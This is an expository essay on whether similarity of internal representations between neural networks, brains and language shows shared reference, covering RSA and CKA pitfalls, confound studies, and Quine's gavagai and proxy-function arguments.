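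To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and repeated the whole analysis on each shuffle, including the search for the best layers. They then rescaled the scores, setting the value that only 5% of shuffles exceeded to 0 and keeping a perfect score at 1. For example, if only 5% of shuffles score above 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items as Huh and colleagues. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are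 near which, but not on the distances between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this result depends on the small sample. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a given car may include anything with wheels, because the sample contains nothing closer. With millions of pictures, both kinds of model find sensible neighbours, but a vision model finds cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car.

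Koepke and colleagues measured the effect with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. With 1,024 items, the score for ten neighbours was 0.135, meaning that on average 1.35 neighbours in ten were shared. With 15 million items it was 0.008, or fewer than one in a hundred. For the single nearest neighbour, the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001. These scores are still far above chance, which is below one in a million for ten neighbours among 15 million. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same large collections. Some of those pairs were closely related, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, which would raise their scores, but the difference is too large to be explained by that.

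The score did not fall when the neighbourhood was always the nearest 1% of items, however large the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is also about 1%, so Huh and colleagues' measure and the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction both concern broad categories. Koepke and colleagues found that the advantage of stronger language models likewise disappeared with ten neighbours among a million items, and returned with neighbourhoods of 1%.

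Short captions, which leave out most of what a picture shows, might explain part of the fall. Koepke and colleagues tested this by writing longer captions for ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, with the help of another AI model. Agreement improved as captions grew to 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. With the longest captions, RSA between vision and language models was 51–58% of its value between two vision models. The equivalent figure for CKA, which gives most weight to the broadest differences among items, was 83–92%.

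They also tested whether the trend that Huh and colleagues reported has continued. It partly has on two of the original measures of language ability, but on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, more recent models have stopped gaining alignment with DINOv2. The line fitted to the older models predicts the newer models' alignment less well than guessing their average would.

Concluding that one state refers to lemons and another to limes requires a match fine enough to separate the two. Results from the colour study, Li and colleagues' word retrieval and Koepke and colleagues' large collections all suggest that independent systems agree well on what sort of thing an item is, but much less on how it relates to the items most like it. So far, these comparisons support a shared geometry of categories.

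### Water and temperature in one model

The studies above compare a model with the world or with another model. Cowley and colleagues compared the water words and temperatures described earlier within a single model, gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model from Google. In one layer, the differences between the states for pairs of water words correlated at 0.62 with the matching differences for temperatures, compared with 0.31 when the labels were shuffled.

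To keep the two subjects apart, they produced the water states from sentences with no temperature figures, and the temperature states from sentences that did not mention any form of water. In the layer that scored 0.62, 95% of shuffles scored below 0.41. The arrangements also matched above chance in all nine layers tested, and in two models with about 32 billion parameters.

The two domains share an arrangement while using largely different patterns of activity. The model does not seem to have a single direction for "hotter" that both sets of states use, which could have explained the shared arrangement. The cosine between a move among water words, such as icy to boiling, and the matching move among Celsius values, such as 1 °C to 100 °C, averaged 0.07, so the two are nearly at right angles. Cowley and colleagues also decomposed the states with a sparse autoencoder, which expresses each state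 as a combination of a few recurring features. "Boiling water" and "100 °C" had none of their 20 strongest features in common.

One weakness of the study is that many of its temperature vectors hardly worked. Adding one to the model's activity should make the model write about that temperature, but in the layer that gave the figures above, only 40% of the Celsius vectors scored more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2. However, poor vectors are more likely to blur a real match than to create a false one, and removing the worst of them did not change the outcome. The data establish that two sets of internal states partly share a geometry, but Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence that the model uses the similarity for anything.

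Similar matches appeared between domains that people link by metaphor. Words for war are arranged like words for argument, with "attack" in the place of "criticise", and words for size are arranged like words for importance. A match between food and ideas was fragile, and in one layer removing a single pair of words made it non-significant. Professions gave a negative result that shows the value of a baseline. The moves among "doctor", "patient", "clinic" and three other medical terms correlated at 0.84 with those among their legal counterparts, well above the 0.62 for water. But about 15% of shuffled pairings correlated at least as strongly, and only two of the ten pairs of professions passed the test.

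The result for water shows that two subject matters in one model can share a structure, so that structure cannot by itself determine which of them a state is about. Cowley and colleagues do not draw this conclusion about reference. Suppose someone had the table of similarities among the water moves, with all the labels removed, and had to decide whether the states were about forms of water or thermometer readings. The table would fit both. If a match in structure were enough for reference, the state for "boiling water" would refer equally to boiling water and to a reading of 100 °C.

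Cowley and colleagues repeated the comparison with Fahrenheit values and again obtained 0.62, which makes the problem clearer. The arrangement of the water words matches both scales equally well, as one would expect, because the scales differ only in their zero and the size of a degree.

A defender of structure can reply that 0.62 is far from a perfect match, and that moves leave out most of what the words mean. Snow is related to skiing and steam to kettles, while no thermometer reading has quite the same connections. Cowley and colleagues' data give this reply some support. When they compared whole states instead of moves, the matches between war and argument and between food and ideas disappeared in gemma-2-2b-it, but the match between water and temperature remained above chance in every layer.

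## How similarity scores mislead

Two systems can get a high similarity score while responding to different properties of the items, or a low score while computing the same thing, even when researchers have paired every internal state with the item that produced it. Dujmović and colleagues demonstrated the problem with high scores in four studies, ranging from a toy calculation to brain recordings.

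### Birds and bicycles, dogs and aeroplanes

In their first study, each object is a point with two coordinates, which stand for two features of its appearance. Two systems turn these points into internal states by different rules. Dujmović and colleagues specified each rule with a kernel, a formula that gives the similarity of two internal states directly from the two inputs x and y. One system has a radial-basis kernel,

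exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 when x and y coincide and falls towards 0 as the straight-line distance between them grows. The constant σ sets how fast it falls. The other system has a cosine kernel,

x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

which depends only on the angle between x and y as seen from the origin. The radial-basis system spreads its states through a space with infinitely many dimensions, while the cosine system puts them all on a circle.

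Dujmović and colleagues sampled 100 birds and bicycles from two clusters, centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 units apart, and 76 degrees apart as seen from the origin, so by both rules birds are similar to each other and different from bicycles. The two systems' similarity tables correlated highly. The researchers then sampled 100 dogs and aeroplanes from clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 units apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so a typical dog and a typical aeroplane are identical under the cosine kernel. This time the correlation was low, although neither system had changed.

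Dujmović and colleagues call the high score for birds and bicycles a mimic effect, in which a confound in the stimuli makes dissimilar systems score as similar. Here the confound is the agreement between distance and angle. The drop for dogs and aeroplanes is a modulation effect, in which the score depends on which stimuli the researcher happens to sample.

### Networks that rely on one pixel

In their second study, Dujmović and colleagues tested whether a match of this kind could occur with real photographs and more categories. Ten categories have 45 distances among them, and two unrelated properties would have to rank those distances in much the same order to produce a match. The team trained a network to rely on a very simple property and tested whether its similarity structure would match that of a normal network.

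They trained VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories such as dogs and ships. From one of its later layers they computed a matrix of distances among the categories. They then searched for ten positions in the image, one for each category, whose distances from each other correlated with that matrix at more than 0.90. In a copy of the collection, they altered one pixel in every photograph, at the position assigned to its category, and trained another network on the result.

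The pixel network classified the altered photographs perfectly but did little better than chance on the originals, so it had learned to rely on the pixel. The ordinary network did not use the pixel. Yet the RSA score between the two networks on the altered photographs was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. Dujmović and colleagues also trained pixel networks on layouts that were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the matrix. These networks classified just as well but had much lower RSA scores, so the high score came from the layout of the pixels.

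The third study used recordings from inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, in two macaques shown 3,200 pictures in eight categories. Dujmović and colleagues arranged white patches of five by five pixels to match the monkeys' matrix, and trained a network that relied entirely on the patches. This network matched the recordings as closely as a network trained on ordinary photographs did, even though the monkeys had seen no patches.

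In both of these studies, the researchers designed the confound to fit a matrix they already had, and such a fit would be unlikely to arise by accident. In the fourth study, Dujmović and colleagues addressed this objection by placing the pixels by hand, following only the hierarchy of the categories. They used scans of human inferior temporal cortex and pictures of human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects and artificial objects. In one layout, the pixels for living things were near the bottom of the frame and those for objects near the top, with humans to the left and animals to the right. Averaged over five such layouts, the pixel networks matched the human matrix, with its 4,186 distances among 92 test pictures, as closely as networks trained on natural images did. Random pixel positions gave significantly lower scores.

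Any property that varies less among animals than between animals and artefacts could have the same effect as the pixels. Outline, colour and texture all follow the family tree to some extent. The studies of colour words and of language and vision models found agreement mostly about broad groups, which is the kind a confound can most easily produce.

Dujmović and colleagues write that wrongly inferring a shared mechanism from a high score is "not just possible but also probable". Their experiments show that the error is possible, but the case that it is probable is weaker, since no real collection of photographs contains telltale pixels, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that a confound explains any published result. In an earlier version of the same paper, *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues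 (2022) describe a plausible case. Many networks classify photographs largely by texture, whereas people rely mainly on shape, yet some of these networks score highly against human visual cortex. A later workshop version, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), argues that such confounds probably exist in the collections researchers use, and that only experiments with deliberately altered images can remove them.

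### Shape or texture

As with colour and ripeness in the red apples, a match between whole matrices can fail to show what a state refers to. Suppose a shape network has one unit, which is 0 for round things and 1 for long ones, and a texture network has one unit, which is 0 for smooth things and 1 for bristly ones. Both are tested with a marble, a snooker ball, a bottle brush and a fir twig. In each network, the marble and the ball are at distance 0 from each other, as are the brush and the twig, and all other pairs are at distance 1. The two matrices are therefore identical, and the RSA score is 1.0.

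The researcher knows which state the marble produced, so the item pairing is correct. But the matrix doesn't show whether that state tracks roundness or smoothness. Calling it the "round" state would be a guess, as would concluding that both networks represent shape.

Now the researcher replaces the snooker ball with a chestnut in its husk, which is round and bristly, and the fir twig with a glass rod, which is long and smooth. The correlation between the two matrices falls from 1.0 to −0.5, although both networks and half of the objects are the same as before.

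With only two shapes and two textures, shape and texture are confounded if they occur together. With more values, the distances between the values of one property must also match the distances between the values of the other, which Dujmović and colleagues call a second-order confound. In their example, one network responds to how surfaces reflect light and another responds to overall shape. Glossy balloons and light bulbs are similar in both respects, and dogs and light bulbs differ in both, so the two networks could produce nearly the same similarity matrix.

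A few well-chosen objects can remove this empirical uncertainty, whereas Newman and Putnam argued for an indeterminacy that no further data would resolve.

Someone who thinks a state gets its meaning from its relations to other states could reply that networks with the same geometry do represent the marble alike, whatever they respond to. In 2022 Dujmović and colleagues conceded that their results did not challenge this view. The 2023 version of their paper adds that the geometry would still depend on the chosen stimuli, and so would any similarity of meaning. The marble state would mean the same thing in both networks if the researcher also showed them a snooker ball, but different things if the other object were a chestnut husk. A defender can avoid this by counting relations to every possible item, but then no experiment with 92 pictures could establish that two states have the same meaning.

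### Features that dominate the geometry

Even without any confound, the properties that a network responds to can contribute very unequally to the distances between its internal states. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about strings of binary inputs. The answer to the easy question depended on a weighted sum of the inputs, and the answer to the hard one on a highly nonlinear combination of them. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the answer to the easy question accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the states and the answer to the hard one for only about 5%.

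Distances reflect variance, so an RSA score mostly reflects the easy feature, which accounts for more of the variance. By this measure, networks trained on both questions looked very similar to networks trained on the easy one alone and very different from networks trained on the hard one alone. Networks trained only on the hard question did not look especially similar to each other. Networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained on several hard questions looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier questions about the same inputs.

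The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), point to two reasons why simple features take up more of the variance than hard ones. The first is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more variance. Training a network on the hard feature before the easy one narrowed the gap but did not close it. The second is that a nonlinear feature can have several quite different representations.

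Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true, such as when exactly one of two lights is on. One network might have a unit for "only the left light is on" and a unit for "only the right light is on", and add the two to get its answer. Another might have a unit for "at least one light is on" and a unit for "both lights are on", and subtract the "both" unit from the "at least one" unit.

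| Lights on | State with "only left" and "only right" units | State with "at least one" and "both" units | Answer in both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Left | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Right | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |

The networks give the same answer to every input, but the Pearson correlation between their matrices of straight-line distances is −0.79. The network with "only left" and "only right" units is in the same state when neither light is on as when both are, while the other network's states for those two inputs are far apart. A researcher who relied on RSA would conclude that the networks have little in common, although both contain information about whether exactly one light is on.

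The geometry can also change while behaviour stays the same. Suppose a network has one unit for shape and one for texture, with the values given earlier, and a researcher tests it with the marble, the chestnut, the glass rod and the bottle brush. Its matrix has a Pearson correlation of 0.5 with both the shape matrix and the texture matrix. An engineer then multiplies the texture unit's activation by ten and divides all the weights that carry it to later layers by ten. The network's output is unchanged for every input, but its matrix now has a correlation of 1.00 with the texture matrix and −0.50 with the shape matrix.

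Variance still matters for robustness and learning. Lampinen and colleagues note that it takes a larger disturbance to change behaviour that depends on a strongly represented feature, and the 2024 experiments show that such features also influence what a network learns next. But a feature's share of the distances is a poor guide to how much the system relies on it. A researcher who labels states by the geometry will tend to find the simple features and overlook others that the system also uses.

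Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each step produces another encrypted number, which decrypts to the correct result. Such a system uses the information in its states systematically, but the encryption is designed to hide that information from anyone without the key. The technique is too slow for many purposes, which may be one reason brains and trained networks use more readable formats. But it proves that a system can compute with a feature that leaves no obvious trace in its similarity structure.

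These results also affect how we should interpret similarity between different systems. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks and brains may look alike because they share the easiest features, whether or not these matter most for what the systems do. They also offer a more optimistic explanation, that efficient computation or learning allows only certain representations. We can't tell which explanation is right from similarity scores alone. Biases like those in the small networks also occur in transformers, the type of network behind language models, but Lampinen and colleagues leave open whether brains have them.

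### Disagreement among measures

A different measure will not necessarily solve these problems, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion. Dujmović and colleagues cite a study in which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared several distance measures on brain data. The choice of measure significantly affected the similarities, and no measure was best in every study.

Many researchers subtract the average state from every state before they compute distances, and this routine step can change which states count as most similar. Suppose a layer with two units has four states: (4, 4), (6, 6), (4, 6) and (6, 4). The states (4, 4) and (6, 6) lie in the same direction from the origin, so their cosine is 1 and they are the most similar pair. Subtracting the average state, (5, 5), turns them into (−1, −1) and (1, 1). These point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1 and they are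 now among the least similar pairs. The subtraction does not change straight-line distances.

CKA gives unrelated states a positive score, which Gröger and colleagues corrected for, and this score can become very large when there are many more units than items. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that standard CKA can reach its maximum for independent random data. This happens because random states in a space with many dimensions lie about equally far from each other, and two sets of equally spaced points have the same geometry. If both systems have p units and the researcher tests n items, the expected score for random states is roughly p/(p + n). With 900 units and 100 items, the expected score is about 0.9.

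The paper also reports that scrambling real neural data, so that responses were no longer paired with the right stimuli, did not drastically change the standard score. A debiased version, which leaves out each item's similarity to itself, is sensitive to whether the items correspond, but it cannot separate two properties that vary together across those items.

### What defenders claim for RSA

Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) argue that representational geometry is a useful intermediate level of description. They say it captures the information in a population of neurons and the format of that information, but leaves out which neuron does what. The exclusive-or networks fit this account well, because their geometries differ in the same way as their formats. But showing that two systems share a format does not show that their states are about the same thing.

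Roskies (2021), in *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging*, is more cautious, and accepts that the states behind a dissimilarity matrix need not be representations in the sense that matters to psychology. They are representations in that sense only if they have a function in the system, the system uses them in a way that helps explain intelligent behaviour, and they can misrepresent.

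Roskies also stresses that the measurements are indirect. A brain scanner detects changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue that each contain millions of neurons, and different groups of neurons in a block can produce the same reading. She concludes that the patterns are "proxy vehicles", and that what researchers find with them is only provisionally representational. But she argues that they still offer a limited but important view of the large-scale structure of neural representation. A classifier trained on scans can show that the patterns for two kinds of object differ, whereas RSA shows how a whole set of patterns is arranged. Roskies thinks RSA compares favourably, as evidence of representation, with a classic experiment in cognitive psychology that researchers have long accepted.

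The pixel networks only slightly weaken this position, since Roskies does not claim that a match reveals which property a region represents. They are a bigger problem for a study that concludes from a match that a brain and a network both represent shape. To establish what a provisional representation refers to, researchers would need the evidence that Roskies leaves outstanding, especially about how the brain uses the patterns.

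Dujmović and colleagues say they are criticising inferences from RSA, not the method itself. In their 2022 version, they suggest that RSA is misleading for selecting models but reasonable for rejecting them, because any mechanistically correct model must reproduce the similarity structure. The exclusive-or networks show that even when a low score rules out that two systems work in the same way, they may still carry the same information and give the same answers.

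### Remedies

The most direct remedy for a confound is to control the stimuli, as with the chestnut and the glass rod. This works for properties that someone has thought of, but natural photographs have many features, and a set that separates shape from texture may still confound both with size or background. Dujmović and colleagues also recommend "controversial stimuli", pictures chosen because rival models respond to them differently. These can expose a false match between the models being tested, but they won't reveal a mistake that two models share, because both will respond in the same way.

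When the stimuli are already fixed, researchers can use partial correlation, which removes from two matrices whatever a third predicts and correlates what remains. Suppose a network's matrix correlates at 0.6 with a shape matrix and at 0.5 with a texture matrix, and the shape and texture matrices correlate with each other at 0.8. Controlling for texture lowers the correlation with shape to 0.38, while controlling for shape lowers the correlation with texture to 0.04, so nearly all of the apparent match with texture came from texture's overlap with shape. However, researchers can remove only the confounds they have measured. If the shape and texture matrices are identical, as they were for the marble, the snooker ball, the brush and the twig, controlling for one leaves nothing of the other to correlate. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that completely eliminates unknown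 confounds when complex systems process complex images.

In model comparison, a researcher builds one matrix from the hypothesis that a region responds to brightness, for example, and another from the hypothesis that it responds to shape, then tests which fits the recordings better. Dujmović and colleagues regard this as a good use of RSA because each matrix corresponds to a definite claim. But the winner is only the best of the hypotheses tested, and when the model is another complex network whose features nobody knows, its matrix no longer corresponds to a definite claim. Grujičić argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that RSA leaves open whether such a network works the way the brain does.

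Researchers can also reweight a model's features until its geometry best fits the brain data. This helps when important features have little variance, but it also makes it easier for very different models to fit. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* applied such reweighting to nine networks with 8 to 201 layers, and a good fit to human visual cortex did not require a particular design.

For the modulation effect, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* offers a method that treats both the participants and the stimuli as samples from larger populations, so a result applies to other pictures of the same kind as those in the study. But if smooth things are usually round in the population of pictures, a larger sample will contain the same confound.

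A newer approach compares decisions instead of overall geometry. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) decodes which category each system's states indicate and how strongly, then correlates these values between systems, picture by picture. Features irrelevant to the task then affect the score much less, however much they vary. The measure still cannot distinguish systems that reach the same decisions using different properties. For example, if the task is to sort marbles and snooker balls from brushes and twigs, the shape network and the texture network will agree on every object.

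## Quine on sentences, structure and reference

Testing a network on a chestnut in its husk can reveal whether it tracks shape or texture. The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought that some uncertainty about reference would remain after every such test. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) argued that two translators could know how a speaker would respond to every possible stimulus and still disagree about which objects the speaker's words refer to, and that no fact would settle the disagreement. He reached this conclusion from the view that language connects to the world through whole sentences, and that the reference of single words is secondary.

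### Sentences before words

A child learns to say "Red" because adults approve when the child is looking at something red and disapprove otherwise. Quine treats this "Red" as a one-word sentence, like "Ouch". The child has learned what to say on certain occasions, which does not require knowing that "red" applies to objects. Children also learn some longer sentences whole and build others by analogy. A child who has mastered "Foot", "Hand" and "My foot hurts" can say "My hand hurts" without having heard it.

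Most sentences have no such direct tie to experience. Quine imagines a chemist who mixes the contents of two test tubes, sees a green tint and says "There was copper in it". The tint prompts this remark only because the chemist has learned other sentences, such as "Copper oxide is green". Quine compares a theory to an arch. The base blocks are sentences like "The stuff has gone green", which people learn to connect with what they see. The higher blocks rest on one another, and the base supports them jointly.

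Words get their use from their place in these sentences. Physicists understand "photon" almost entirely by knowing when to assert the sentences that contain it, so learning what photons are is largely part of learning the theory. Even a word like "rabbit", which a child may first hear on its own, begins as a sentence that is appropriate when a rabbit is nearby. It becomes a term when the child can combine it with other words. "Rabbit" and "White" can both be appropriate when a brown rabbit sits in the snow, but "The rabbit is white" requires the same object to be a rabbit and white.

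To describe how a sentence relates to experience, Quine defines its stimulus meaning for a given speaker as the class of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it, paired with the class that would prompt dissent. A visual stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eye over a short period. Quine chose stimulations rather than objects because a good enough fake rabbit would prompt assent to "Rabbit" just as a real one would.

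Quine calls a sentence an observation sentence if its stimulus meaning hardly varies from one speaker to another. "Red" is a clear case and "Rabbit" comes close. "Bachelor" is not one, because the faces that prompt a speaker to assent depend on whom the speaker knows.

For Quine, the resulting structure consists of sentences related by implication and support, which makes it very different from a table of distances. Observation sentences connect it to experience, and terms connect the sentences to one another. In "Things and Their Place in Theories" (1981), Quine describes science as a conceptual bridge of our own making that leads from sensory stimulation to sensory stimulation. He did not intend this as scepticism, since the description already refers to external things, namely people and their nerve endings. He thought nothing was more certain than the existence of sticks and stones.

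### Gavagai

Quine tests this picture by imagining a linguist who must translate a language without an interpreter, related languages or a shared culture to rely on. He calls this task radical translation. When a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai", the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test the guess, the linguist must ask "Gavagai?" in many situations, but must first work out how the speakers say yes and no. If they answer questions with "Evet" or "Yok", the linguist can repeat their own remarks back to them and take the answer that usually follows as "yes".

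Suppose every test shows that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning. The linguist can then translate "Gavagai" as a sentence, but as a word it could still apply to rabbits, to brief temporal stages of rabbits, or to undetached parts of rabbits. It might also name the single scattered object made up of all rabbits, or the universal rabbithood. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are all the others, and anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage and a part of one. An experimenter could separate colour from ripeness by choosing better apples, but could not produce a rabbit without rabbit parts.

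The linguist could ask, as the rabbit moves across a field, whether this is the same gavagai as before, but would first have to decide which local expression means "the same". A yes suggests that a gavagai is an enduring rabbit if the expression means "are the same", but a rabbit stage if it means "are stages of the same animal". The linguist can keep either version consistent with everything the speakers say by adjusting the translation of plurals, articles and words for identity together. Quine uses the term "analytical hypotheses" for these decisions about how to divide sentences into words and match the words with English. He holds that no fact makes them right or wrong, which is a stronger claim than that nobody can find out which are right.

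In "Ontological Relativity" (1968), Quine used the example of the Japanese phrase for "five oxen", which contains a numeral, a classifier used in counting animals, and a word that corresponds to "ox". One analysis attaches the classifier to the numeral, and the last word then applies to each individual ox. Another treats the last word as a mass term like "cattle", which the classifier turns into "head of cattle". The whole phrase means five oxen on both analyses, but they differ on what the last word refers to.

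### Proxy functions

The rival translations of "gavagai" all involve things found where a rabbit is. Quine later developed a more general argument without this restriction, which Reynolds calls Quine's favourite in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*. Quine concluded that all possible evidence leaves open what words refer to, and he called this "inscrutability of reference".

A proxy function f assigns an object f(x) to each object x in the domain, and no two objects have the same proxy. Quine uses it to reinterpret every term at once. A name for x now refers to f(x), and a predicate that was true of x is now true of f(x). If a relation held between x and y, the reinterpreted relation holds between f(x) and f(y).

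A domain of three animals is enough to illustrate this. Pip is a rabbit, Rex is a dog and Mog is a cat. Rex chases Mog, Mog chases Pip, and there is no other chasing. The language contains only the three names, the predicate "is a rabbit" and the relation "chases". The function f maps Pip to Rex, Rex to Mog and Mog to Pip.

| Term | Ordinary reading | New reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Pip" | Pip | Rex |
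| "Rex" | Rex | Mog |
| "Mog" | Mog | Pip |
| "is a rabbit" | True of Pip only | True of Rex only |
| "chases" | Holds from Rex to Mog and from Mog to Pip | Holds from Mog to Pip and from Pip to Rex |

Every term has changed its reference, but every sentence keeps its truth value.

| Sentence | Ordinary reading | New reading | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pip is a rabbit" | Pip is on the list for "is a rabbit" | Rex is on the new list | True |
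| "Mog is a rabbit" | Mog is not on the list | Pip is not on the new list | False |
| "Rex chases Mog" | The relation holds from Rex to Mog | The new relation holds from Mog to Pip | True |
| "Mog chases Pip" | It holds from Mog to Pip | It holds from Pip to Rex | True |
| "Pip chases Rex" | It does not hold from Pip to Rex | It does not hold from Rex to Mog | False |
| "Something chases a rabbit" | Mog does | Pip does, in the new sense | True |
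| "Everything chases something" | Pip chases nothing | Rex chases nothing, in the new sense | False |

The language has 12 basic sentences, three with "is a rabbit" and nine with "chases". The seven missing from the table are false on both readings.

The general proof follows the steps of the logician Alfred Tarski's definition of truth, which builds up a sentence's truth value from what its terms apply to. Nelson (1997), in *Proxy functions, truth and reference*, notes that Quine's argument can be stated precisely in terms of this definition.

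1. Basic sentences keep their truth values. By definition, the new relation holds between f(a) and f(b) exactly when the old one held between a and b. Identity sentences also keep theirs, because f(a) and f(b) are the same object only if a and b are.
2. The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts, so it does not change either.
3. Suppose that a condition such as "x chases something" holds of f(a) on the new reading exactly when it held of a on the old one. Every object in the new domain is the proxy of exactly one object in the old domain, so the condition holds of everything, or of something, on one reading exactly when it does on the other.

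The proof works for any number of objects, even infinitely many, and for languages with more predicates. But it requires reinterpreting the predicates as well as the names. If only the names changed and "chases" kept its ordinary meaning, "Mog chases Pip" would be true only if Pip chased Rex, and Pip does not chase Rex.

Proxies can also come from outside the original domain. Quine's best-known illustration replaces each object with its cosmic complement, which is the whole physical universe apart from that object. Different objects have different complements, so this assignment is a proxy function. On the new reading, "rabbit" applies to the complement of each rabbit. "The rabbit is on the lawn" then relates the universe without the rabbit to the universe without the lawn. The sentence is still true exactly when the rabbit is on the lawn, so speakers use it on the same occasions as before.

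Pointing at the rabbit does not obviously rule out this reading. In "Ontological Relativity", Quine observes that people often point to one thing to indicate another, as when someone points to a petrol gauge to show that there is petrol in the tank.

Observation sentences also remain tied to the same stimulation. The new reading changes what the word "rabbit" applies to inside longer sentences, but the whole sentence "Rabbit" still goes with the same patterns of light. Quine concludes in "Things and Their Place in Theories" that what matters to a theory is its structure, not its choice of objects. Bertrand Russell and Frank Ramsey had said something similar about unobservable objects, and Quine extends it to all objects because he regards even rabbits as posits of a theory. In "Structure and Nature" (1992), he repeats that there can be no evidence for one set of objects over another if a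 proxy function connects them. He presented this as a result about evidence and method, and he continued to believe that rabbits exist.

### Reference and whole sentences

Proxy functions don't change the translation of whole sentences. The linguist translates "Gavagai" as "There's a rabbit" whatever the word applies to. Quine also defended a more radical thesis, the indeterminacy of translation. According to this thesis, two complete translation manuals could fit all the speakers' dispositions and still give conflicting translations of the same sentence. One translation might even be true and the other false, provided that no stimulation would prompt anyone to assent to either.

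Quine thinks this freedom is smallest for observation sentences and grows with distance from them. It is greatest for sentences like "Neutrinos lack mass", which a linguist could translate into the newly studied language only by inventing words or stretching the meanings of old ones. He concedes that he cannot offer a real pair of rival manuals, because producing one would require translating a whole language a second time while deliberately avoiding the first solution.

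The two theses therefore have different support. The proxy-function result has a short proof, but concluding from it that reference is inscrutable takes further argument. The indeterminacy of sentence translation is a conjecture about what two complete manuals could look like. A philosopher could accept that every sentence has one correct translation and still find reference inscrutable. Similarly, a researcher might know that a network's state represents that a rabbit is there without knowing whether any part of the state refers to rabbits.

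### Objections to inscrutability

In "Identity and Predication" (1975), the philosopher Gareth Evans argued that Quine had underestimated how much speakers reveal when they combine a noun with an adjective. A rabbit is a white rabbit only if its whole coat is more or less white. Speakers who assent to "white gavagai" in just those cases are paying attention to where a rabbit begins and ends, which they would have no reason to do if "gavagai" meant "undetached rabbit part".

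When speakers see a brown rabbit with a white tail, they assent to "white tail" and dissent from "white gavagai". Suppose that "gavagai" applies to undetached rabbit parts and "tail" to undetached tail parts. Then "white tail" is true only if "white" applies to some part of the tail. That part is also a part of the rabbit, so "white" and "gavagai" both apply to it, and "white gavagai" should be true too, even though speakers dissent from it.

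A defender of the translation can reply that adjectives in this language work differently, so that "white" followed by a noun applies to the undetached parts of white things of that kind. This rule is systematic and gives the right answers, but stating which parts count requires mentioning whole rabbits and whole tails, so it looks like a roundabout version of the ordinary translation. The translation by temporal stages is easier to defend. Some metaphysicians, such as Theodore Sider, hold that English nouns apply to momentary stages, and that a stage "was white" if it has the right connection to an earlier white stage.

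Robert Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, counts Evans among several critics who have offered possible counterexamples, and notes that others have suggested adjustments to deal with them. He finds this literature short on detail, which matters because only a worked-out grammar can show whether the adjustments succeed in every combination of words.

Evans's argument does not refute the proxy-function version. If "gavagai" applies to the cosmic complements of rabbits and "white" to the complements of white things, then "white gavagai" is true exactly when there is a white rabbit. The brown rabbit with the white tail is not a counterexample, because its complement and its tail's complement are different objects. Evans could still object that a theory of meaning should explain how people understand new combinations of words. People judge that a rabbit is white by looking at the rabbit, and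 mentioning the rest of the universe adds nothing to the explanation.

This objection works only if explanatory value counts as evidence about reference. Quine would accept the preference for rabbits as a sensible working rule. He says something similar about linguists who translate a short expression as "rabbit" and a longer one as "rabbit part", on the grounds that conspicuous wholes are more likely to have simple names. He regards such a rule as harmless unless someone mistakes it for a law about how people speak.

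A wider objection is that Quine admits only evidence about sentences. The proof shows that the truth values of sentences do not determine what their terms refer to. To conclude that nothing determines reference, he also needs the premise that any fact about reference must affect which sentences speakers accept, and when. A critic can deny that premise. Rabbits cause people to say "rabbit" in a way that the rest of the universe does not, and perhaps that causal link, or the word's history, makes it refer to rabbits.

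Quine's main defence of the premise is that language is a social skill, which people can learn only from publicly observable cues about what to say and when. If two interpretations fit all those cues, he thinks nothing in the language makes one right and the other wrong. This defence is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't follow from a child's learning from public cues that the child learns nothing beyond them, and the rabbit's role in causing the utterance is public too. Quine could reply that "causes" can also be reinterpreted, a move that Putnam later made famous. The proof does not decide between Quine and the critic, because it is about truth values and they disagree about what else could fix reference.

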